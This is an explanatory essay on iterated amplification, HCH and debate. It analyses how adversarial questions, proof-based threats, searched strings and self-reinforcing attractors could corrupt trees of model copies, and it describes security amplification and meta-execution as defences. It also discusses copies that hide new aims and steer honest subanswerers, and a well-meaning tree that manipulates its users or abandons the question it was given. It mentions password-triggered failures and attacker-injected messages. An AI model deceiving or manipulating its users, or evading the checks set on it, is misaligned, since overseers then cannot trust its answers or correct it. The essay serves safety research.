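# Adversarial questions and corrupted subtrees in iterated amplification and debate

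## How a tree of questions works and how part of it can go wrong

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training an AI system to answer questions so hard that no person can answer them or even grade the answers. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of an AI model answer those, and the person combines their answers. A new model then learns to produce the combined answer in one step, and the cycle repeats with harder questions. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) described the method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* and tested it on small computing problems. Many writers call the method IDA, for "iterated distillation and amplification".

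One objection to the method is that a question in the tree it builds could corrupt whoever answers it. People sometimes change their aims or lose their judgement after reading something, and a model that closely imitates a person would presumably be affected in the same way. If that happens, the answer passed back up the tree may mislead everyone above.

### Work that nobody can mark

A machine-learning system needs a signal that separates good outputs from bad ones. The rules provide it in Go, but for most useful work people provide it by demonstrating the task or judging the result, which stops working when the task is too complex for them. Christiano and colleagues give economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples, since one person can't do such work or take in enough of it to judge someone else's. Waiting to see how things turn out is slow, and they suggest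 it would take ten years for the design of a public transit system. Using a quicker proxy, such as users' reported satisfaction, gives the system an incentive to make results look better than they are.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by how much help the person needs. A person can demonstrate the easiest tasks. With harder ones, such as a robot's backflip, the person can't demonstrate the task but can easily tell when the robot gets it right. With still harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to find, so a second system has to point it out, and that system's criticism may also be flawed. More recently, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) proposes using one superhuman system to expose the flaws in another's outputs. The specific danger it addresses is an AI research agent that sabotages the company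 using it by producing false results.

Amplification and debate are both meant to give a person questions small enough to judge well. Amplification breaks a large question into smaller ones, while in debate two capable systems argue until only a narrow point remains for the person to settle.

### One round of amplification

Suppose Ruth has to decide where a team of eight should have lunch on Friday. She could do this alone, but she has several copies of a model to help her.

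Ruth splits the question into three: what each of the eight can eat, which restaurants within ten minutes' walk have a table, and what lunch costs at each of them. A separate copy of the model answers each subquestion. The answers show that one colleague has a peanut allergy, two are vegetarian, and three restaurants have room, and they list the price of lunch at each restaurant. Ruth combines these answers by ruling out the restaurant that cooks in peanut oil and comparing the other two on price, and she chooses the Lebanese place on the corner. This is the amplification step, in which Ruth and the copies together do better than one copy would alone.

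The next step is distillation, in which the training program stores the question with Ruth's final answer, leaves out the subquestions, and trains a new model to produce the answer directly from the question. After training on many such pairs, the new model can answer lunch questions without help. In the following round, Ruth gets a larger question, such as how to plan the team's two-day visit to another office, and "where should they have lunch?" is now a subquestion that a single copy of the new model can answer.

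If H is the human and X is the model, each round replaces X with Distill(Amplify(H, X)). At the start X answers at random, so Ruth ignores it, and the first useful model learns only what she can answer without help. To save her time, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to predict how she splits questions and combines answers, and that model generates most of the training data instead of her. In a summary of the method, OpenAI described the hoped-for result as a fully automated system that can handle highly composite tasks even though it started with no direct training signal for them.

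In *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Cotra (2018) compares the loop to AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that taught itself by using a fast network's guesses to guide a slow search, then training the network to predict what the search would find. The comparison holds only up to a point, because the score decides who wins at Go, but amplification has no external score for its answers. The only standard for a good answer is implicit in how Ruth chooses to combine the pieces.

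If the imitation were perfect and the loop never ended, Ruth would answer her question by consulting copies of herself, each of whom could consult further copies, and so on down. This idealised tree is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a version with a global limit on the number of calls, and removing that limit gives HCH. Nobody can build HCH, but it describes what the trained model should approximate. Each question and its answerer form a node, and a node and all the subquestions beneath it form a subtree.

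The model learns to give the answers that the tree would give, so if part of the tree produces a bad answer, that answer goes into the training data along with the good ones. This problem remains even though the finished model has no tree inside it. Training uses only one level of splitting per round, and the final model may reach its answers by a quite different route.

In debate, two AI agents see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent said the most useful true thing. One agent's win is the other's loss, and training rewards each for winning. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali.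 Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument the two opponents choose, not everything relevant to choosing a holiday. After training, the agents can give their opening answers and skip the argument.

Debate also produces subquestions, but a debater defending one side answers them. In amplification, an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion, and there is no opponent to object.

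### How one bad node reaches the top

Cotra lists conditions that IDA seems to need, including that both steps preserve alignment. A system that is aligned with what the user wants before a step must still be aligned after it. The hope is that amplification preserves alignment because each copy of the model keeps acting just as a human assistant would. The objection is that the wrong question could make even a human assistant act badly, so a copy that acts just like one could too.

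A question may contain, or lead its answerer to discover, an argument or threat strong enough to change what the answerer wants. Bad judgement alone could also corrupt the answerer. The corrupted answerer still sends an answer to the parent node, but chooses it for its effect rather than its accuracy. It also writes the subquestions for the level below, so honest copies further down end up serving its goals. Everything that leaves the subtree passes through the corrupted node, so the whole subtree counts as corrupted even if most of its answerers are sound.

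The parent's own views are unchanged, but it receives an answer that appears to come from a copy of itself, written in the usual style, and builds on it. Its own parent does the same. By the time the error reaches the top, it is part of a conclusion that several honest answerers have endorsed, and the distillation step then trains the next model to give that conclusion.

A tree of useful size gives such errors a great many places to start. Let each question split into five, with six levels of splitting below the top question. The tree then holds

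1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 + 15,625 = 19,531 questions.

Suppose that each answerer is very good and fails only once in 10,000 questions, at random and independently of the rest. The tree's 19,531 questions will still produce about two failures on average (19,531 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 1.95). The chance of no failures is 0.9999 to the power 19,531, or about 14%, so the chance of at least one is about 86%.

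One failure does not always spoil the final answer. If the top question asks for a total cost, one wrong price at the bottom shifts the total only a little. If it asks whether a design has any dangerous fault, the answer may depend entirely on the one node assigned to check the faulty beam. The direction of the error also matters, because a parent can follow up a false report of a fault by asking for details, whereas a false all-clear looks exactly like a true one. Ruth would soon find out that a restaurant on her list does not exist, but if the copy that looked into diets fails to mention the peanut allergy, she sees no sign that anything is missing.

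The parent notices an error when it conflicts with another subanswer or with a fact the parent already knows or can easily look up. But splitting a question well tends to remove such conflicts, since efficient subquestions do not overlap and the parent delegated them because it did not know the answers.

Four-fifths of the questions are at the bottom of the tree, and an error there has to get past six parents to reach the top. If each parent lets a wrong subanswer affect its own answer half the time, the error reaches the top once in 64 cases. Across all levels, this gives about 0.04 damaging failures per top question, so roughly one final answer in 25 goes wrong. If parents pass errors on nine times in ten, the average rises to about one damaging failure per top question. These pass-on rates are invented, and real ones would vary between questions, but they show that how often the final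 answer goes wrong depends at least as much on how well parents catch errors as on how often nodes fail.

Unlike a random slip, a turned answerer can try to get a wrong answer past the parent. Because it is a copy of the parent, it has a fair idea of which answers the parent would find plausible and which it would double-check, and can choose accordingly. This pushes the pass-on rate towards one. A turned node near the top also controls far more of the work than one lower down, since each of the five nodes directly under the top question heads a subtree of 3,906 questions, a fifth of the tree.

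### Failures that voting removes and failures that it repeats

Engineers commonly guard against unreliable parts by using several and taking the majority result. Reliability amplification likewise combines several runs of a system to lower its rate of random failure.

Put three independent copies at every node and let them vote on its answer. The vote goes wrong only if at least two of the three fail. With a failure rate p of 1 in 10,000, the chance of that is

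3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸,

or about 3 in 100 million. Across all 19,531 questions the chance of even one failed vote is now about 1 in 1,700, where before it was 86%. The calculation assumes that the three copies at a node share one set of subanswers, on which each subquestion has already had its own vote. The cost is then three times the original, or 58,593 answers. If each copy instead asked its own five subquestions, and three more copies voted on each of those, the same tree would need more than 36 million.

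Even against random failure, voting works well only if the failure rate is already low. At 1 failure in 100, three copies per node still leave an average of about six failed votes in the tree, and it takes five copies per node to bring that down to 0.2. Voting also needs answers that can be counted. Three honest copies of Ruth may name three different restaurants, all of them fine, and then have to talk it over to reach a majority. Voting can do very well on work made of small steps with checkable answers. A personal web note, *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks*, reports that a system called MAKER voted across independent samples from a language model and completed a million steps without an error. The note adds that MAKER had a deterministic way to verify its steps, and that the hard part of using language models as checkers is making their errors independent.

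An adversarial question is one that makes its answerer stop answering in good faith or fail badly, whether or not anyone designed it to. Failures on such a question are not independent, because the same question can make every copy of the answerer fail. In *Universality and security amplification*, Paul Christiano, who first proposed IDA, illustrates the difference between independent and shared failures using copies of himself. He supposes that one day in a million, a copy might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A group of copies can deal with this, since two of them are very unlikely to have the same bad day. But a clever argument might convince a copy that it ought to sabotage the group, and showing that argument to ten copies would produce ten saboteurs. He calls this second kind of situation an "attack".

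The arithmetic supports his point. If a question corrupts every copy that reads it, every vote is corrupt, however many copies vote. If it corrupts each copy independently with probability 0.9, a majority of three is corrupt with probability 0.972. Voting is then slightly worse than relying on a single copy, because a majority exaggerates whichever tendency the voters already have.

An average failure rate hides this difference. "One failure in 10,000" could mean that an answerer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any question, or that one question in every 10,000 makes its answerer fail every time and the rest are harmless. If the tree's questions are a fair sample, both readings predict about two failures among the 19,531 questions and an 86% chance of at least one. Voting lowers that chance to 1 in 1,700 on the first reading but leaves it at 86% on the second, because the copies all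 give the same bad answer. On that reading, rerunning a suspicious question will also seem to confirm the bad answer.

The sample is also unlikely to be fair. Answerers ask whatever questions they find useful, and some lines of inquiry may lead to dangerous questions far more often than others. Nobody has measured how common such questions are for a careful human reader, so the second reading of the figure is an illustration, not an estimate. It does show that even very good evidence of a low average failure rate cannot resolve the objection. Christiano uses a separate name, security amplification, for the task of combining answerers into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them.

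### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested the training loop on five toy problems. In one, the model had to work out where a given item would end up after repeating the same scrambling of 64 items up to 63 times. In another, it had to find the length of the shortest path between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links. The others involved chains of variable assignments, sums over patterns of bits, and labels in a branching structure. For comparison, they also trained models on the same problems with the correct answers supplied.

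Amplification nearly matched the comparison models. It needed modestly more training steps and about twice the computation per question, but far less outside help. It used between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the procedure that splits questions, while the comparison models used tens of millions of correct answers. Ordinary errors also accumulated with depth. Accuracy fell slightly with each further level of splitting because a parent answer could be right only if several subanswers were all right.

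A hard-coded program, not a person, split the questions, which were short strings from a vocabulary of 10 to 30 symbols. The program had no aims that could be changed and could not be persuaded of anything, so the experiment could not test the objection, and was not meant to. Christiano and colleagues say that their results give no evidence even on the more basic question of whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

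The program did contain a small example of a parent checking a subanswer. To find the distance from one point to another, it asked the model for the first step along the route and tested whether that step was next to the starting point. If not, it returned a question mark. This test was reliable because the program could look up the link directly. If the step passed, the program asked for the remaining distance, added one, and returned the total. It had no comparable test for this second subanswer, so an error in the remaining distance went up the tree even when the first step was valid.

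For real tasks, Christiano and colleagues argue that copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than a human team, since all of them are trained only to solve the problem they receive and there are no incentives, politics or conflicting preferences to manage. That assumption is safe when a hard-coded program splits the questions, but when a model imitating a person splits them, it holds only as long as no question in the tree could persuade that person to do something other than solve the problem.

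## Questions that could turn a human answerer

A researcher can work for decades without meeting a question that makes her want to deceive her colleagues. Her record is only weak evidence that a large tree of questions would contain none, because the tree would take one person's thinking much further than anyone has gone.

Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, gave a rough idea of how far. A commenter called cousin_it asked him what a limited HCH could do if each copy of the person had one day to think and could ask ten questions, with ten levels in all. Christiano guessed that, with the right person and a slightly stronger version of the model, it could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity. He added that most people are less optimistic, and cousin_it objected that nobody becomes fluent in calculus in a day. Whoever is right about physics,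 that tree holds

1 + 10 + 100 + … + 1,000,000,000 = 1,111,111,111 questions,

which comes to about three million years of one person's thought at a day each. Some of those days would go to questions quite unlike any that shaped the person's judgement.

Engineers call a version of this problem distributional shift, where a model performs worse on inputs that differ from its training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model to find bone tumours on images from its own X-ray machine, and the model learns to rely on a slight difference in colour between healthy and diseased bone. A second hospital's machine renders colour differently, so the model may classify every patient there as healthy. Anyone who knows that the model relies on colour can also adjust it to get the diagnosis they want. Engineers call an input that misleads a model in this way an adversarial example, and an adversarial question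 is the equivalent for a human answerer.

In this analogy, evolution and upbringing are a person's training data. People judge sensibly in familiar situations, but in very unfamiliar ones their sense of what matters may be little better than random.

People have a defence that the X-ray model lacks. They can reason a matter through, notice that the conclusion clashes with their gut reaction, and stop. Explicit reasoning has also worked on subjects our ancestors never met, such as contract law and quantum mechanics, whereas image classifiers can fail on pictures almost identical to their training data. But the defence fails when reasoning and feeling go wrong together, as when someone badly wants a conclusion and finds arguments for it. Cults recruit intelligent people this way. The defence has also been tested mostly against other people, so its record is a poor guide to how well it would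 work against a computer searching for ways past it. The analogy gives a reason to expect that some questions would turn a careful person, but it doesn't indicate how many.

### Arguments that convert people

Words can change what people want. Over the last century, political ideologies led many people to drop their earlier goals and take on demanding new ones, which often included recruiting others and suppressing rival ideas. Parties, armies and states formed around these ideologies, even though many of the arguments that convinced people were unsound.

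How much text it takes to turn a reader is less clear. Several book-length manifestos have turned large numbers of people. It is much harder to imagine 280 characters, the traditional limit for a Twitter post, turning a thoughtful reader, but that doesn't prove they couldn't.

Ideological arguments look like the most manageable of the dangerous questions that people have proposed. The designers can choose whom the tree copies, and they would presumably pick someone who does not fall for slogans. They can warn her to watch for arguments that put pressure on her values. They can also collect training data only while she is at work and in a serious frame of mind, so that the model learns from her careful thinking instead of her casual political arguments.

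Copying one person also changes the odds, because the copies are vulnerable to the same arguments. An ideology that converts one reader in a thousand can build a movement by reaching millions of different readers. In a tree of copies, it will most likely convert nobody. But if the chosen person is the one in a thousand, every copy that reads the argument is at risk, and people can't reliably predict which arguments would work on them.

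Even an argument that persuades a human answerer may only get her to take one action, without changing her goals. Someone who gives to a charity after a good pitch may have already cared about the cause and only needed prompting, and she can return to her ordinary life with the same aims. A turned answerer would have to hold a new aim firmly enough to work against people she had meant to help, and to hide that aim from them.

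### A proof that contains a threat

A threat can make someone act against the task without changing her values. Suppose one of Ruth's copies has built a formal model of some part of the world and wants to know whether the model has bad consequences she has missed. She runs an automated theorem prover, a program that searches for formal proofs. It returns a valid proof that unless she acts in a certain way, someone will simulate many copies of her up to this moment and torture forever every copy that refuses.

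Ruth cannot tell whether she is the original or one of the simulations, so if she refuses, she may be the one who suffers. This is harder for her to dismiss than for most people, because an answerer in the tree is already a copy. She checks the proof for mistakes and finds none. Unless she is extraordinarily brave, she sends her parent whatever answer the threat requires. The subtree is now corrupted, even though she would still describe her values exactly as she did that morning.

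This threat is more worrying than an ideological argument because it works through careful reasoning, so a calm temperament helps much less than it does against propaganda. She could question the proof's assumptions, since a proof only shows that its conclusion follows from them, and a formal model of the world contains many that are open to doubt. She could also adopt a policy of never giving in to such threats, which would leave anyone who could predict her with no reason to make one. But she would have to keep to that policy while believing that she might be tortured for it.

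Nobody has yet met a convincing argument of this sort, so if such arguments exist, they must be uncommon among the ideas that people have explored. Even if the enormous space of possible questions contains a credible threat, as pessimists expect, it endangers the tree only if some answerer comes across it. That depends on where the answerers look and what programs they run.

Copies of the human answerer may have reason to explore decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, even though threats like this come up there. Designers may need a good deal of decision theory to finish making advanced AI safe. People have made progress in the field while avoiding lines of thought they considered dangerous, but it is hard to say whether a billion copies could all avoid them as well.

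### Strings that nobody has read

Ideologies and threats are ideas that a person can understand. But a question could in principle be any string of characters, and some strings might change a reader without expressing an idea, much as flashing lights can set off a seizure.

There are certainly plenty of strings. With 26 letters and a space, the number of different messages of 280 characters is

27²⁸⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁰⁰.

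Almost all possible strings of text are gibberish, and no human has ever read almost any of the meaningful ones. The human brain evolved without any systematic check for messages that could exploit it. It would be surprising if people had already written the texts that would affect them most, so some unread string could plausibly affect a reader far more than any existing text.

The size of the space also helps the tree. If one string in a trillion were harmful, there would be some 10³⁸⁸ harmful strings. Yet if all 1.1 billion answerers in the ten-level tree drew their questions at random, the chance that any of them would meet a harmful one would be about one in a thousand. The answerers would actually ask each other about subjects such as lunch, mathematical lemmas and reactor designs, in sentences a person would write, rather than drawing strings at random.

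So the harmful strings become a serious danger only if something searches for them, or for a property correlated with harm. An answerer could start such a search innocently, for example by asking a program to generate millions of candidate answers and keep the one that a copy of her rates highest. The top-rated text could be the best answer, or it could be one that does something odd to the copy reading it. Picking the extreme result from a very large set is enough to create this risk, even if the program wasn't designed to cause harm. A search for a mathematical model of the world that fits some data could have a similar result if there are no limits on the kind of model it can return.

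### Accident, search and attack

The source of a dangerous question affects how likely it is to turn the answerer. A reader who picks library books at random will rarely find one that changes her politics. Someone who knows her well and wants to convert her may be able to do it with far fewer books.

An answerer may come across an unsettling argument by accident while doing ordinary research. Some subjects lead to such arguments more often than others, but nobody is selecting them for their effect on her. History is fairly reassuring about these accidents, since people have done a great deal of research and few of them have wanted to deceive their colleagues as a result.

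That record covers only the kind of thinking that human brains do. Designers can't learn anything from it about a theorem prover or an open-ended search that an answerer starts on a powerful computer, because such a program can reach results that no chain of human thoughts would. A process inside the tree can also start choosing questions for their effect on whoever answers them. An answerer who has turned could do this with her own subquestions, since she has a good idea of what would turn a copy of herself.

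One argument for optimism is that designers develop safeguards deliberately, while dangerous questions mostly arise as accidental by-products. As computing power grows, deliberate effort should use it more efficiently than accident does, so the safeguards should stay ahead. This argument is reasonable when the questions arise by accident, but it is much weaker once some process in the tree is choosing questions to corrupt people, because that process is also deliberate and can use the same computing power.

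Critics have pointed out that an account limited to these two sources leaves out attackers. A hostile AI system outside the tree that wanted to influence its answers could run the kind of search that the answerers avoid. It could look for a message that seems harmless but leads some part of the tree, while working on it, to write an adversarial question itself. Telling answerers never to run strange searches would not help, because the attacker has already run the search and the tree receives only the result.

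The defence is a narrower claim, that early users might run the tree in a world where no AI-assisted attacker can get a message into it, so it would need to withstand only what it encounters in its own research. That assumption may be fair for a sealed machine working on pure mathematics, but it is a large one for anything else, because a stranger may have written any web page, email or dataset that an answerer reads. The defence also depends on timing, since a world that can build such a tree would probably contain other capable AI systems, some with different aims.

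The proposed remedies do not all address the same source of danger. They include rules against risky searches, very short messages, inspectors who read other answerers' work, and debates over whether a question is safe to read.

### Patterns that repair themselves

A rival account holds that the danger lies in ordinary habits of thought rather than in the exceptional question that all these stories require. Those habits might gradually lead a tree of people astray, with no attacker and nothing that anyone would recognise as dangerous.

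The central idea, the attractor, comes from the mathematics of repeated processes. Here it means a set of messages such that a person who receives one tends to send another from the same set. For example, copies of a person might each have two weeks to work on a question. If very sad questions make the person write very sad subquestions, sadness is an attractor and can spread down the tree from copy to copy. The process still ends, because eventually a copy answers without asking anything further.

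The answers passed back up the tree matter more because they determine what the user finally reads. A pattern in them may not survive, since each parent also sees the original question and several other answers. But its chance of surviving each level may be high, in which case it can last for many levels.

An attractor is stable because it repairs itself. A precisely tuned sequence of flashes that made its viewer reproduce it would be a poor attractor, because one small copying error could stop it working. A way of framing a problem is much more robust. Suppose Ruth begins by treating the team lunch as a question about money. Her copies send back prices, discounts and the cost of a taxi. If one answer mentions a peanut allergy, she may well treat it as the extra cost of a special meal, which brings the stray answer back into the frame. Whoever reads her summary then starts out thinking about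 money too.

Tone could spread in the same way, and so could an argument that everybody should be working on something else, or an apparent solution to the whole problem that each reader feels she must pass on. An answerer might include a joke against her better judgement because it is so funny, and a conspiracy theory could spread similarly. Apart from the conspiracy theory, none of these is necessarily harmful. They become harmful when they spread because they suit human psychology, regardless of whether they help answer the question. Sound reasoning could be an attractor too, but there is no particular reason to expect one pattern of good thinking to suit every question.

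A small calculation shows why depth matters. Follow one line of answers up the tree, and suppose that at each level a healthy answer has a 2% chance of falling into some unhelpful pattern, while an answer already in the pattern has a 1% chance of escaping. After n levels, an answer that started healthy is in the pattern with probability

⅔ × (1 − 0.97ⁿ).

The chance that a copy has the habit is about 11% after six levels and 63% after a hundred, and it levels off at two-thirds no matter how healthy the first answer was. The percentages are invented, and real answers depend on several other answers at once. But no single step in this process looks like a failure. Each copy is only a little more likely to pick up the habit than to drop it, yet in a deep enough tree this makes the habit more likely than not.

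Attractors and adversarial questions also differ in how designers might deal with them. In machine learning, adversarial examples have proved almost impossible to eliminate, but they seldom matter unless someone is looking for them. Human nature leads people into attractors without anyone looking for them, but a change to the set-up, such as different instructions or a different person, may remove an attractor altogether. Language models also have recurring patterns, and *models have some pretty funny attractor states* reports some from connected copies of Anthropic's model Claude.

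On this account, poor answers are a more likely harm than sabotage. They are a milder failure in one respect, but harder to catch, because everyone is trying to help and an inspector who reads the transcripts for signs of bad faith will find none. A large tree of copies, like a large bureaucracy, can produce something that none of its well-meaning members would have chosen. Questions that require a change of outlook are the worst case. If Ruth knows that her philosophical views may be mistaken and asks her copies for whatever arguments might change them, she is asking for the messages that are best at persuading her, and those may have little to do with the truth. Her final views could depend heavily on the ones she started with.

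Supporters of imitation can reasonably reply that human researchers also pass ideas along and get stuck on fashionable ones, so attractors that would ruin a tree of imitated researchers should also ruin ordinary human research. Enough faithful copies of people should reach any solution that those people could reach by themselves.

The tree differs from ordinary research in ways that weaken this reply. All its answerers share one person's blind spots, while a real field includes people who find each other's assumptions absurd. A researcher returning after a weekend remembers nearly everything she thought, including doubts she never wrote down, but a copy in the tree gets only a written message. A copy may also hesitate to send back a half-formed worry because the parent expects an answer.

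Designers could reduce each of these differences. They could imitate several people with different views, and let a copy ask for the most useful thoughts so far, without insisting on an answer, then improve on them and pass them up. Both changes would make the tree more like an ordinary research community, but also harder to imitate. The tree could still fall into attractors, as research communities can.

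### A definition with several solutions

HCH has a related problem in its definition, which refers to itself. Definitions of that kind can have more than one solution.

To see how, call the person Hugh, as Christiano does, and treat all the copies he can consult as one question-answering machine. Imagine the machine as a table T that lists an answer to every possible question. Let F(T) be the table that Hugh himself would produce if he could look things up in T. The definition requires that

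T = F(T),

so that the machine's answers match the answers Hugh would give with its help. Mathematicians call such a T a fixed point of F. Now suppose that Hugh deals with one particular question by asking the machine the same question and repeating what it tells him. If the table has "yes", Hugh says "yes", and if it has "no", he says "no". Both tables satisfy the definition, and neither involves any work on the question. If he instead always reports the opposite of what the machine tells him, no table satisfies it.

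In a comment on Christiano's post, cousin_it suggested that some solutions might be much stranger. There could be a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. If Hugh consulted the machine on every question, a table with that answer in every entry would fit the definition perfectly. The answers in another solution might express an irrational belief that God exists and that nobody can communicate the proof. Since designers can only approximate HCH, cousin_it asked whether the approximation would lead to the right solution.

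Christiano agreed that HCH may have a class of solutions. He said this depends on whether the questions are "well-founded", which means that every chain of subquestions eventually stops. He thought that if a bad solution exists, designers have to rule it out and should not count on a method finding the right one automatically.

Well-founded questions remove the ambiguity. Hugh answers the questions at the bottom without help, so each has only one possible entry. Those entries settle the questions one level up, which depend only on the ones at the bottom, and so on to the top. Another commenter, Vaniver, described a way of working that should have this property. Hugh answers the questions he can and splits the ones he can't, and he can attach a record of the questions already asked so that a copy will notice when a chain of questions loops. Then the universal answer has to enter through some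 actual question and can't persist merely because every copy has read it from another.

Training brings back some of the difficulty, because IDA never runs the full tree and each round of training amounts to applying F once more. For well-founded questions, perfect imitation would give the right answers after as many rounds as the question has levels. For other questions, the process may never settle. If messages have a maximum length, there are finitely many tables, so applying F repeatedly must eventually repeat a table. The process could then cycle forever, as it would with the Hugh who always reports the opposite.

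Imperfect training can also give a model that is scored on predicting people an incentive to make them easier to predict. If copies of the model supply the subanswers that a person reads, subanswers that push her into a predictable state make her next answer easier to match. Designers can reduce this effect by training mostly on the work of people the model has not influenced, but this uses human time that amplification is supposed to save.

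### Well-meaning answerers who mislead

One critic of the adversarial-question account points out that even an uncorrupted answerer with excellent values might mislead people. This challenges the arguments so far, in which misleading answers are a sign that something has gone wrong with the answerer.

Even if the chosen person would never deceive her users, a tree of her copies might. The tree has far more ability to affect the world than one person does, and what people do depends on what they are able to do. How someone behaves on a salary is a limited guide to what she would do with a trillion dollars, because her plans might change completely even if her values stayed the same.

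The critic's example is deliberately artificial. The tree receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and the person answering knows that replying "42" will save the world, while any other reply will doom it. She replies "42". Her users would surely want her to, so in one sense the system has done what it should, but it has also failed to answer a very easy question.

A more realistic case involves users who ask the wrong question. Suppose an accurate answer to their question would do some good, but the tree can find another question whose answer would do a thousand times as much. A person who cared about the users might answer the better question instead, or shape her reply to lead them to it. If a sound tree would sometimes manipulate its users for their own benefit, manipulation does not prove that any part of the tree is corrupted, which undermines an obvious test for corruption.

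Defenders can answer that the first such system should be a modest research assistant that works on whatever question it receives, even a poor one, and helps its users design something wiser later. Many people who favour IDA have roughly this in mind. But the case for trusting IDA is that the model imitates a trustworthy person, and a trustworthy person does not always do what she is told. If designers want the model to stick to its task even where that person wouldn't, they need a reason other than imitation to think it will be safe in those cases.

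Checking that each answer is on topic would not be enough, because the check limits what a person can send without changing her reasons for sending it. If she believed that only the reply "42" could save the world, and her users blocked that reply, she would look for a way to convey it through the replies they allowed.

How much this matters depends on how often the person would have a strong reason to depart from the task. Most employees answer the question they are given even when they can think of a better one, and misreporting a fact like the capital of France would achieve nothing important. But the questions that designers most want to ask can have much larger consequences. If users ask for the missing piece of a design for human-level AI, the answer could change the course of history, and the person giving it would know that. Whether the effects take minutes or years makes little difference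 to her. Her reasons to stay on task could be strong enough for every earlier question but not for the most important one.

The "human" in HCH would also probably be a human process rather than one person, since a real project would more likely collect its training data from a group of researchers with software and outside advisers. That affects nearly every argument above. An argument that converts one member may not persuade her colleagues, and a group can require two signatures before anyone runs a risky search or sends a surprising answer. Thinking about a single person is still useful, if only because it is easy to assume that a group would cope without asking how. A group can also bring back the politics and conflicting preferences that Christiano and colleagues hoped copies of a single model would avoid, and its members can persuade each other of things they would have rejected alone.

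## Splitting the input so that nobody sees all of it

Even a careful group has little protection against a message that would corrupt anyone who reads it. To achieve security amplification, Christiano proposed meta-execution, which organises the work so that nobody reads the whole message.

### Counting the cost of an attack

Christiano judges an answerer's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes it behave badly, meaning it fails to do even roughly what its users want. The share of random inputs that cause trouble would be a less useful measure, because a clever attacker might need only an afternoon to write a message that random sampling would almost never produce.

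Each round of security amplification starts with an answerer that replies in, say, one second. Many runs of that answerer then work together for a day as a group that is harder to attack than any single run. Distillation trains a fast model to imitate the group, and the next round starts from that model. Without distillation, an answer from the second round would take 86,400 days, or about 237 years, because each round multiplies the answering time by the number of seconds in a day.

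The rounds have to multiply the difficulty of an attack, because adding to it is far too slow. Suppose an attacker needs one day to find an input that corrupts the original answerer. If every round doubles the time, then after 20 rounds the attacker needs

2²⁰ = 1,048,576 days,

or nearly 2,900 years. If every round only adds another day, the attacker needs 21 days. Difficulty is hard to express as one number, since an attack that costs a person months of thought may cost a computer very little. Christiano asks only that some reasonable measure of it rises sharply.

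These rounds are meant to remove weaknesses that the model copied from a person, and the model does not have to become cleverer during them. If they succeed, designers could also let the model pick the best of millions of candidate answers, with much less risk of picking one that exploits a flaw in its judgement.

### Whether alignment needs this much security

Before the proposal appeared, Wei Dai, a computer engineer and frequent critic of IDA, told Christiano he agreed that AI designers should think like security engineers. But Dai hoped they could align an AI system without making it withstand hostile inputs.

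Christiano wanted systems to withstand attackers no smarter than the best AI that anyone could build with the available computing power. A smarter attacker could probably get in some other way, such as by defeating the machines' physical protection. He argued that ordinary security holes are worse because an attacker can use them without being much smarter than the defender.

Wei Dai doubted that this limit on the attacker made the job easier. He knew of two ways to secure a computer system: proving it secure, or finding its holes before an attacker does. A proof would need a precise definition of "no smarter than the best available AI", which nobody has. Hunting for holes fails against an even slightly smarter attacker, who can find holes the defenders missed.

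Christiano thought the only serious candidate was adversarial training, in which a "red team" looks for inputs that cause disasters and the designers train the system to handle them. Wei Dai replied that a red team can find only some kinds of flaw. A person also has to teach the red team what counts as a disaster, and she will not recognise every disaster herself. Christiano then described the idea behind security amplification: start with a system that handles most inputs well, and repeatedly shrink the set of inputs it handles badly. He acknowledged that this idea did not use his limit on the attacker.

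Another commenter pointed out that an AI system might misbehave only when its input contains a certain password, or a pair of files that is extremely hard to construct. Attackers could not produce that input, so the system would look secure by Christiano's measure, but the system itself might be able to choose when it fails.

Christiano later argued that security matters even when there is no attacker. To keep up with other AI systems, an aligned one will need to search through many possible actions for the one its evaluator rates highest, and such a search tends to find the evaluator's flaws. Wei Dai thought that the danger depends on how the search is controlled. An overseer who knows the situation can decide how many candidates to test and avoid kinds that might trigger a flaw, whereas a training program follows limits its designers set in advance. This is a good reason to prefer searches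 that an overseer controls, but she can't avoid triggering flaws in her own judgement that she doesn't know about.

### How a group can read a sentence that none of its members sees

Meta-execution turns a question into a collection of linked messages. A message contains text and sometimes pointers, which are labels that stand for other messages or for copies of the model. A copy that reads "which of [red] and [blue] is larger?" can work out that it has to compare two things, but it sees neither unless it follows the pointers.

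A copy can do four things: follow a pointer to see what is there, create a new copy, message a copy and read the reply, or finish by replying to whoever asked it the question. The program that carries out these steps never alters an existing message or copy. When a copy answers a question, the program keeps the original, which has no memory of the exchange, alongside a new version that remembers it. This saves the copies from working out who else relies on a message before they change it.

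Each copy also has a budget of steps. Christiano suggests a billion for the first copy, which passes on part of its budget whenever it asks for help. A copy that runs out has to reply immediately, even if only to explain why it needs more.

In his first test case, reading a magic phrase makes every copy fail badly, for reasons nobody knows. The phrase is "not playing solitaire", and an email to the group includes the sentence "Tom is not playing solitaire".

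The first copy sees only "the string with list of characters [1]". It asks other copies to find the spaces and group the letters between them, and receives "the sentence with list of words [2]". The pointer [2] refers to five copies, each of which has read one word and can answer questions about it, such as whether it is a name or a verb.

Another copy asks them such questions and works out that the sentence is "the assertion that [3] has property [4]". Pointer 4 leads to "does not have property [5]", pointer 5 to "is currently doing [6]", and pointer 6 to "playing the game [7]". Pointer 7 leads to the copy that read "solitaire". The group can now say who the sentence is about and whether he is busy, although no copy has seen the three words together.

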